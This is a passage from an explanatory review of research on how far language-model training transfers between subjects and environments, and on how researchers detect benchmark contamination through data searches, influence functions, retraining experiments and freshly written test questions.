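This is weaker evidence against transfer than it sounds, because "outside" here means the other two subjects taken together. The maths model improved at code as well as maths, but it lost so much in the knowledge-heavy subjects that its overall result outside maths fell by 1.8 points. The model trained on knowledge-heavy subjects improved significantly at maths. When the researchers repeated the maths training with a small Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points outside, and the second gain was also significant.

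Hu and colleagues conclude that RL transfers between subjects with similar patterns of reasoning. Maths and code both proceed by definite steps, whereas a legal question may require someone to weigh conflicting evidence in a long document. They also found little transfer among the knowledge-heavy subjects. After RL in finance, a model's score fell from 6.42% to 4.84% on a legal test and from 3.26% to 1.28% on a medical one. But with scores this low before and after, the model may have been failing to answer in the required form, in which case the scores are weak evidence of its grasp of law or medicine.

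The pattern is clearer across a wider range of subjects. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and "simulation", which here means predicting a program's output without running it. They took 3,000 problems from each subject and used RL to train a separate copy of a Qwen2.5 model on each set, at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

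Maths, code and science scores rose after practice in other subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only after practice in the subject being tested. Practice in other subjects also helped less on harder tests. It helped with MATH500, a fairly easy maths test by current standards, but much less with AIME, a competition for strong school students, and hardly at all with the hardest tests.

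Cheng and colleagues hypothesise that Qwen2.5's pre-training included a lot of maths, code and science, so RL in almost any subject could bring this knowledge out. They did not test this by varying the pre-training, but Zhang and colleagues did so on a small scale, and their results fit the hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved at maths even when the rewards were random or wrong. A rise in a Qwen model's maths score is therefore weak evidence that practice in another subject taught it anything about maths, especially as its pre-training may have included some of the test questions.

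The largest gap in the study was on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Five open models with RL mainly in maths or science scored 1.2% or less. Two models that Cheng and colleagues had trained on all six subjects, including these puzzles, scored 39.4% and 45.2%. But the test gives partial credit, so even a solver who filled in the grid at random would score some points. The five models may therefore have failed mainly because they did not answer in the required format, and brief practice with it might have closed part of the gap.

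### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Hu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both studied extra training by RL. A developer can also use the same problems for supervised fine-tuning (imitation), and whether skills transfer may depend on which method the developer chooses.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared RL with imitation on one set of maths problems. They started with three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pre-trained. They trained one with RL, rewarding each correct final answer, and the other two to imitate correct solutions by a larger Qwen model. One of these two imitated solutions with long chains of reasoning, and the other imitated solutions without them. The researchers then tested all three copies on maths, on other kinds of reasoning such as science, code and planning, and on tasks that need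 little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation.

| Average score (%) | Maths | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation without long reasoning | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The averages for other reasoning come from the individual test scores, because two of the printed averages do not match them.)

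Imitating long reasoning was nearly as good as RL for maths. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained with RL improved, while both copies trained by imitation became much worse. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise false statements, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3% after imitation of long reasoning. A score that low suggests the model had stopped answering in the expected way, and it may not have forgotten any facts.

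In RL the model learns from its own attempts, whereas in imitation it learns to reproduce another model's text, including habits of style that have nothing to do with maths. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's token probabilities much more than RL did. RL mainly affected words that connect steps in an argument, such as "but" and "so".

They also compared more than 20 existing models with the models these were made from, using a "transferability index":

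$$TI = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in maths}}$$

Models trained with RL consistently had higher index values than those trained by imitation. But the index can mislead when a starting score is low or the gain in maths is small, so the raw scores are a better guide. In the controlled experiment, the copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, against 79.6 for the copy trained with RL. The imitation copy had barely improved at maths, and its score on a single planning test had risen from 10.7% to 69.3%.

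In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the narrower question of whether a model could cope with a changed rule in a task it had practised. In their card game, a player combines the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as ten. In the test, the instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the models learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left".

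RL raised the scores under the changed rules, and imitation lowered them. In the text version of the card game, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model went from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with imitation. In text navigation, its accuracy at each step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with imitation, probably because the model trained by imitation kept giving compass directions. The pattern was the same in versions of both tasks with images. However, RL raised the card game scores by only about three points, and the model still failed most of the time under the new rule.

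The title also overstates the contrast. Chu and colleagues gave the model some supervised fine-tuning before the RL, which they found it needed to produce answers in a stable format. With the same total amount of computing, Zhang and colleagues' models did 10.8% better on the hardest problems when they learned to predict worked examples before RL than when they had RL alone.

Better examples might also help imitation to generalise. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes this case for models that handle both images and text, and proposes filtering the examples to narrow the gap between imitation and RL. It also notes that small models can sometimes reason better after imitating a stronger model than after RL. Poorly chosen examples may therefore cause some of the damage that researchers have blamed on imitation.

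### Why the results differ

Huan et al. and Hu et al. both used RL to train a model on maths alone. One model improved almost everywhere and the other became worse outside maths, so the choice between RL and imitation cannot explain why the results differ.

The starting models probably explain much of the difference in results. Qwen3-14B-Base had not learned to behave as an assistant. It scored only 10.0% on questions about a conversation and 10.7% on the planning test, and RL raised these scores to 28.2% and 65.4%. Training it to imitate maths solutions raised the planning score by about as much, which suggests that almost any training would have taught the model to finish a problem and state an answer. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had already imitated the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so their model had probably made these easy gains before the experiment began.

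The researchers also differed in what they counted as outside the training domain. Huan and colleagues counted code and science as outside maths, and performance on both improved. Hu and colleagues included law, medicine and finance, and they weighted each test by its number of questions, so a few large tests could determine the result. If they had tested their maths model only on maths and code, they would have reported successful transfer. Chu and colleagues tested only within the original task.

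If the hypothesis of Cheng and colleagues is right, pre-training is another difference between studies. Open models have usually been pre-trained on a great deal of maths and code, so a study will tend to find transfer to those subjects but not to an unusual type of puzzle.

Model size may also have mattered, since one experiment used a model with 14 billion parameters and the other used one with 1.5 billion. But Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models, and found that gains in the practised subject grew more with size than gains outside it. Longer training widened this gap too.

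### From one environment to another

Most of these experiments used questions with a single answer, but developers increasingly train models as agents, which take a series of actions and respond to the results. An agent has to learn how its environment works as well as how to reason, so it has more to relearn when the environment changes.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were a shopping website, a quiz with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a simple grid world. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

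Agents improved by 15 to 79 points in the environment where they had practised. In the other four, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. The smaller model's success rate on household tasks rose from 13% to 92% after practice on those tasks, but was 11% after practice in the crafting game. Practice could also lower scores elsewhere. The larger model's score on the shopping website fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after it practised in the grid world.

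Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its success rate on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. The spreadsheet experiment by Chi and colleagues fits this pattern, since the model had the same tools in training and in the finance tests. If this holds for larger models, a developer might need to build one environment for each piece of software, but not one for each task people do with it.

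*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports much more transfer, although for a different skill. Its models simulate the environment in which an agent acts. For example, given a command that an agent has typed into a terminal, the model predicts what the computer would print. The developers used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter model, with no previous training in such simulation, on terminal data alone. Its score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. It also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 on calls to other software tools.

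The developers think the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. That is plausible, since terminal commands and tool calls look quite different. But the gains in the other areas appeared within the first ten steps of RL, so the model may just have learned what kind of prediction the grader preferred. A model that predicts an environment well may also still not act well in it.

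The type of environment may partly explain why these results differ so much. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training generalises further when the environment gives the agent rich information about its current state and the tasks require complex planning. A real terminal, for example, produces longer and more varied output than a grid world. If so, a developer who wants transfer would do better to build a few detailed environments than many simple ones.

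### From gradable tasks to open-ended ones

Toner asked how far gains in maths and code would spill over to work that a computer cannot grade. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this question with conversation in *Where and What to Reward?*. A request for advice on a difficult email, for example, has no answer key, so developers often use a reward model, a separate model trained on people's preferences to score each response.

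Yin and colleagues varied the training tasks and the grading method separately, whereas previous comparisons had usually changed both together. They used RL to train versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 5,000 prompts that were maths problems, chat requests or a mixture. The grader was either an automatic checker that compared the final answer with the correct one, or a reward model that scored the whole response.

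| Training | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths with an answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Half maths, half chat, with a reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first two columns appear to show strong transfer. Practice at chat improved maths almost as much as practice at maths did, and both improved code by about 24 points. Maths practice was clearly better only on the AIME competition (14.3% against 11.7%) and on MBPP, a second code test (61.1% against 56.4%). Maths improved mostly because the model made fewer reasoning mistakes, and better formatting contributed very little.

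The results for conversation were different. RL on maths raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, although the training included no conversation, but the score was more than twice as high with chat practice. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, all with answers that software could check, reached only 30.3. For the best conversation, the model needed both open-ended requests and a grader that could judge them.

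The starting score of 4.3 calls for caution in forecasting, because it belongs to a model fresh from pre-training, and some of the rise to 29.9 probably came from learning to answer the user at all. In the opposite comparison, the model that practised chat may have had some indirect training in accuracy, because the reward model reflects people's preferences, which depend partly on whether an answer is correct. Another AI model judged the conversations, but the advantage of chat practice persisted on a second benchmark after an adjustment for length and formatting.

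Most of the gains in maths and code came within the first 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving as the researchers added chat requests. The early gains look like RL bringing out what pre-training had already taught, as Cheng and colleagues supposed. Conversation depended more on direct practice, even though a model's pre-training text must contain many examples of conversation.

### Whether transfer grows with size and variety

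The main limitation of all these experiments is that the models were far smaller than frontier systems and were trained much more narrowly. The largest had 35 billion parameters, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Their extra training typically covered one subject or environment, with between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of problems. A leading developer can train a much larger model on many subjects at once, and that model's pre-training data will have included traces of almost everything.

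There are reasons to expect more transfer at that scale. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from the same English text when they later learned Python. If the result of Zhang and colleagues also holds at that scale, broader pre-training should give RL something to build on in more subjects.

The post-training experiments offer little direct support for this, however. Xi and colleagues found an average gain in unpractised environments of about 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.4 points for the 7-billion one. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of transfer at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and models of every size that Zhao and colleagues tried failed on the letter puzzles. These size ranges are all small compared with the gap to a frontier model, so the experiments would not detect a trend that appears only in larger models.

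The evidence on variety is also mixed. When Cheng and colleagues combined their six sets of 3,000 problems, the resulting model matched or beat the specialist models in their own subjects. Xi and colleagues likewise report better overall results from training in several environments. But these models had practised the subjects in which they did well, so a developer could get the same benefit by training on every subject, without any transfer to new ones.

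A proper test of varied training needs subjects that the model has not practised, and Cheng and colleagues included two such benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, and LiveBench, which covers a mixture of tasks. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with RL on about 92,000 problems in six subjects, scored 35.8% on IFEval and 18.6% on LiveBench. A competing model with narrower training, mostly in science and maths, did slightly better, with 39.6% and 19.8%. At 32 billion parameters, the broadly trained model was level with the best competing model on IFEval and ahead on LiveBench, by 34.3% to 28.8%.

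Six subjects may be too few to make a difference. Some people in the industry expect RL to generalise, as pre-training did, once it covers hundreds or thousands of environments. To test this, a developer would need to train otherwise identical models on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, and then measure each model's performance in environments held out of training from the start.

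## Searching the training data for the source of a success

Experiments on small models can show how transfer works, but not where a large commercial model got a particular ability. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's training data. The three main methods are searching the data for matching text, removing the suspected data and retraining the model, and estimating how much each document contributed to an answer.

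### How the three methods work

A text search checks whether a test question, or a long run of words from it, appears in the training data. It can cover a whole corpus, but it misses reworded questions. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which reworded test questions affected a model's score even though searches for matching words did not detect them. A match also shows only that the text was in the training data, not that it affected the model.

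Retraining a model without the suspected data can show whether that data contributed to the success. But each set of suspected data requires another training run, so researchers usually do this with much smaller models and have to guess whether the result holds for the large one.

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining a model without retraining it. Suppose a model is a single number, and training sets it to the average of ten data points. The average is 11, and one of the points is 20. If we remove that point and retrain, the average of the other nine is 10, so the output falls by 1. With an influence function, we instead use the trained model to calculate how quickly the average would move if that point counted slightly less. This gives an estimated fall of (20 − 11)/10 = 0.9, which is close to the true fall of 1.

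For a language model, the influence of a document $x$ on an answer is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

- $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and $\nabla f$ describes how it changes as each weight changes.
- $L(x)$ is the model's error in predicting the document, and $\nabla L(x)$ describes how that error changes with each weight.
- $H$ describes how the error on all the training data curves as the weights change. It accounts for how firmly the rest of the data hold the weights in place.

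A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers have to approximate it, for example by treating the model's layers as independent. Ruis and colleagues checked their approximation on fine-tuning data, where retraining is feasible. Removing documents chosen by influence score lowered the retrained model's accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random.

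### PaLM and Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google AI program had taught itself a language. The program was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. A *60 Minutes* post, reproduced by Futurism, said that the program spoke a language "it was never trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, said on air that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program could "translate all of Bengali".

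Critics soon found Bengali in the training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, had pointed to Google's own paper on PaLM, which gave Bengali as 0.026% of the data. If that percentage is a share of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, the model was trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali. Google replied that it had never denied that the data included Bengali, and that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in the language but nobody had trained it to translate.

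Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a conference in 2022 that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. If so, the model learned to translate between the two languages from separate text in each, which would be impressive transfer.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for such sentences in PaLM's training data. They used software to label the language of each word or word piece, and kept the passages that contained both English and one of 44 other languages. They then used another model to represent the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, and paired sentences in the two languages that had nearly the same meaning.

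They found more than 30 million translation pairs. About 1.4% of the passages in the training data mixed English with another language, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. Bengali had far fewer pairs than French, but it did have some:

| | French | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in that language alone | 109,994,921 | 826,933 |
| Passages that also contain English | 6,743,637 | 64,012 |
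| Passages with at least one translation pair | 1,929,032 | 16,138 |
| Translation pairs | 6,618,381 | 43,046 |

Pichai's statement was therefore wrong, unless nearly all of the Bengali pairs are mistakes by the software. Briakou and colleagues expect the software's accuracy to vary between languages, but the French pairs were good. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The same system scored 38.1 when trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard collection.

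The pairs came from ordinary documents, such as a scientific abstract printed in both English and French. Languages with more text in the corpus also had more translation pairs (the correlation was 0.94), as one would expect if nobody had selected them. Some pairs had the same format as a translation test. The label "French:", which researchers often use to prompt a model for a translation, came before a translation 415 times, but "Bengali:" only twice. PaLM had therefore been trained directly on translation, although its developer had not planned this. A developer can sincerely say that it did not train a model for a task even when the model has had direct training in it.

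To find out how much the pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on a sample of PaLM's data. They then repeated the training after replacing the 0.5% of examples that contained translation pairs with other text that mixed two languages. The table shows the models' BLEU scores for translation into English, with either zero or five sample translations in the prompt.

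| | With translation pairs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, four common languages, no samples | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, four common languages, five samples | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion parameters, four common languages, no samples | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, four common languages, five samples | 30.4 | 27.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, 29 rarer languages, five samples | 6.6 | 5.0 |

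The four common languages are French, German, Spanish and Italian. Without samples, the smaller model lost 59% of its score when the researchers removed the pairs, but the larger one lost only 7.5%. The larger model seems to have learned more from weaker evidence. Even when its training text was supposed to be entirely English, it scored 17.3 on the common languages without samples. The software had probably missed some foreign text, and languages that share an alphabet with English also resemble it in other ways.

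PaLM is more than 60 times larger than the 8-billion-parameter model. If the trend continues, PaLM could probably have translated French quite well without any translation pairs. The experiment doesn't settle the question for Bengali, one of the 29 rarer languages. The small models could barely translate these languages even with the pairs, so removing the pairs couldn't lower their scores much. PaLM scored 35.4 when translating from Bengali into English with five samples.

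PaLM had relatively few Bengali pairs to learn from. The smallest set of French pairs that Briakou and colleagues used to train a conventional system had about 550,000, nearly 13 times as many. PaLM probably also relied on what it had learned from ordinary Bengali text and from translations between other languages. If so, there was a good deal of transfer after all, though not to a language the model had never seen.

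### Which documents help a model to reason

It is harder to know what to search for when a model solves a maths problem than when it translates, because thousands of documents may each have helped a little. Ruis and colleagues therefore used influence functions to study two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pre-training data for one question would have taken about as much compute as pre-training itself, so they sampled 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

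They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required simple mathematical reasoning. The reasoning tasks included calculating expressions such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, and solving an equation for $x$. For each question, they ranked the sampled documents by influence and checked whether any of the top 500 contained the answer.

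| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The answers to the reasoning questions might be missing from the influential documents because they were not in the sample at all, so Ruis and colleagues checked for this. For 13 of the 20 sums, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained answers to individual steps. The models had these answers in their training data but apparently did not rely on them. For slopes and equations, the researchers found only three such steps, so the absence of answers among the influential documents is weaker evidence there that the models did not rely on them.

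The most influential documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. One was a short JavaScript program that divided the difference in height by the difference in horizontal position. Documents that gave the method in code or mathematics were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. The answers to factual questions usually each depended on different documents.

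Ruis and colleagues call what the models learned from these documents "procedural knowledge". This finding is evidence against the view that models can only retrieve stored answers, as Chollet's video game program did. But it doesn't support the strong transfer view either, because the documents taught the same procedure that the question required. Influence scores for slope questions generally did not correlate with those for other kinds of reasoning. In Chollet's terms, applying a learned procedure to new questions of the same kind is local generalisation.

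Computer code, however, was unusually influential for all three kinds of problem, and pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange appeared near the top of the rankings ten times as often as expected by chance. Learning to program may therefore help a model with several kinds of mathematics, although the study did not test this by removing code from the training data.

The study's main weakness is that it searched only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on a few rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents were clearly relevant. They also repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly did not find the same pattern. However, they ignored the fine-tuning data and studied only very simple mathematics. They accept that models sometimes retrieve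 memorised answers to reasoning questions.

### Random rewards and memorised questions

Cheng and colleagues mention the finding that Qwen models can improve at maths even with random or wrong rewards, which memorisation may explain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points when they gave out rewards at random, 24.1 points when they rewarded incorrect answers, and 29.1 points when they rewarded correct ones.

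Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the improvement must already have been in the model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave it the first 60% of each question and checked whether it could write the rest word for word, instead of searching its training data. They did the same with Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size.

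| Questions completed word for word | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

In one case, a related Qwen model received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect $n$th power, and then answered it correctly. Nobody could guess that question from those words. Qwen2.5-Math, released in September 2024, could complete questions from the 2024 AIME competition but none from 2025. Each year's competition has only 30 questions, but together with the MATH500 result, this difference is strong evidence of contamination.

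Finding contamination does not show that it caused the gains from random rewards. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, and trained the model with RL on problems of five and ten steps. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and collapsed with reversed rewards. The researchers concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH500 by bringing out memorised answers.

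The comparison isn't perfect, because long calculations with decimals differ from MATH500 in more than their novelty. The researchers also gave partial credit for nearly right answers, whereas the reward for maths problems is usually all or nothing. On MATH500, some of the gain came from the model getting used to the prompt format. The original model did much better without the standard chat format, and RL largely brought it back to that level.

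*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to "clipping", which is how the RL algorithm limits the change in a token's probability at each update. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, so clipping does not restrain its rise, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. In Qwen's case, they may have strengthened a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu and colleagues agree that clipping has this effect, but think that it mainly strengthened memorised answers.

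Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect to memorisation, while *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open. The review notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, as would be expected if contamination caused them. But it also cites researchers who found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and think the strength of the original model matters more. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training questions were not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data, although this would not rule out contamination of the test.

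*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes another experiment that memorised questions cannot easily explain. The researchers trained OLMo-2, an open model, with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of maths problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, as they did for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The strings contained no maths questions for the models to recognise. The instruction may have prompted useful habits that some of the random updates then reinforced.

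Under any of these explanations, random rewards did not teach Qwen2.5 new mathematics, so the MATH500 gains that Yin and colleagues found in a Qwen model may not reflect new learning either. Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in the later Qwen3 models. But Qwen2.5 was not just reciting answers, because after RL with correct rewards on the new arithmetic problems, it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, whereas Llama did not.

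### What frontier models remember of a coding test

Outsiders can question a commercial model about a test in much the same way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a popular benchmark made from 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. The original programmers' solutions are public, so a developer could easily include them in the pre-training data by accident.

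OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the solution to each task and up to 15 turns to test what the other model could recall. Other models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest examples. All three tested models could reproduce details of some of the problems or their solutions.

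Some of OpenAI's examples are stronger evidence than others that a model had seen the solution. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number, but it described the problem and gave the exact change to the code, including the line numbers. This is hard to explain unless it had seen the solution. GPT-5.2 also gave the right change for another task, but it had received a hint that a program should not query its database when the username is missing. A good programmer could have guessed most of the solution from that hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but these were old lines that the solution deleted. It might have learned them from an earlier copy of the project without seeing the solution.

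OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the possibility that the setting had been added in a later version of the software. This useful knowledge came from training, but the model could have learned it from the software's published release notes without ever seeing the benchmark.

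OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen, and stopped reporting them. It did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so we cannot calculate what the scores would have been without contamination. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of that improvement may have been real. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for which its method found fewer signs of memorisation and no fully memorised solutions. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so a low score there can also be misleading.

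### What a match can prove

A model's success on a question is weak evidence of transfer if the answer was in its training data, but finding the answer there does not prove that the model recalled it. The model might have solved the problem without it, just as the larger model in the PaLM experiment could still translate French when the translation pairs were removed from its training data. The influence scores for simple sums also suggest that a model can work out an answer by a general method even when the answer is in its data.

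To show that the data caused the success, researchers have to retrain the model without them, or at least estimate the result of doing so. Even then, the answer can depend on the size of the model. Someone who studied only the 1-billion-parameter model would have concluded that most of its ability to translate common languages came from translation pairs, and might have wrongly assumed the same about a much larger model.

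A search that finds no match does not rule out a source in the training data, because it can miss rewordings and translations. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to their English factual questions in documents in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Asking a model to complete test questions has a similar weakness, because a model may have learned something from a question without being able to recite it. Researchers can be more confident that a question is new to the model if it did not exist when training ended, so many now write new tests or alter old ones. They can also set tasks with no known solution, such as finding undiscovered flaws in software.

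Even a perfect search that found no match would rule out only copying. The model could still have been trained on the same type of problem, just as the Cohere models had been trained on many explanations of how to calculate a slope.

These methods are also much more informative about pre-training than about post-training, where developers do most of their expensive training on particular tasks. Briakou et al. and Ruis et al. both searched pre-training data. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so what it learned may not appear in any document. If a company paid for a thousand spreadsheet tasks, a search of the web pages used in pre-training would not find them. To trace an ability to that practice, researchers would need a list of the developer's RL environments and would have to retrain the model without some of them.

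## Fresh and altered test questions

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended. Some researchers therefore write new questions like those in an existing test and compare the model's scores on the two sets. Others change details of an old question that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands it, such as the numbers. A few also change the rules, so the model must apply familiar reasoning under unfamiliar conditions.

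A question about kiwis from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) can illustrate these changes. The new numbers and rule are made up for this example.

| Version | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| Changed numbers | The same, with 31 on Friday and 47 on Saturday | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
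| Irrelevant sentence | The original, but five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| Changed rule | The original, with every number written in base 9 | 212 |

In base 9 we carry at nine instead of ten, so 44 means 4 × 9 + 4 = 40. The three days total 40 + 53 + 80 = 173, which is 2 × 81 + 1 × 9 + 2, or 212 in base 9.

A model that still answers 190 after the numbers change has probably memorised the answer, which is targeted training in its narrowest form.

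The irrelevant sentence led two models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, to subtract the five small kiwis and answer 185. They did the rest of the calculation correctly, so they had not just memorised an answer. They may have learned from many similar questions to use every number in the question. This explanation also fits the targeted-training view, because the habit works only on questions like those in training.

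Failure in base 9 is harder to interpret, because the model's skill may be limited to base 10 or base 9 may be more difficult. Success would be some evidence of transfer, unless the model was also trained on base 9.

### New questions of the same kind

GSM8K is a set of primary school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with 7,473 questions for training and 1,319 for testing. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 similar problems without help from a language model. They named this new test GSM1k and kept it private.

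A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those of the old problems. They also gave people sets of four old problems and one new one, and rewarded them for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems, compared with 4.36 new ones.

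Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, but the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test, because they doubt that the company removed the test questions from the training data of only its largest model.

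GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples, though, so a model that had trained on GSM8K's 7,473 practice questions would be well prepared for GSM1k. In Chollet's terms, success on GSM1k is local generalisation.

### Contests held after a model's release

Private tests like GSM1k are expensive to make, and outsiders can't check them. Mathematics contests regularly supply new public questions. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on these questions within a few hours or days of each contest. A model usually attempts each question four times, and its score is the average.

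Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination when they compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. To allow for a change in difficulty, they looked at how human contestants of the same rank did in each year. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 contest than expected from this comparison, and QwQ-Preview-32B did about 40 points better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest.

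GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests from 2025. It scored 95.0% on AIME, where the top 1% of human contestants scored 84.4%, and 88.3% on HMMT, where the top 1% scored 66.8%. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after all four contests, so its developers could have trained it on the questions.

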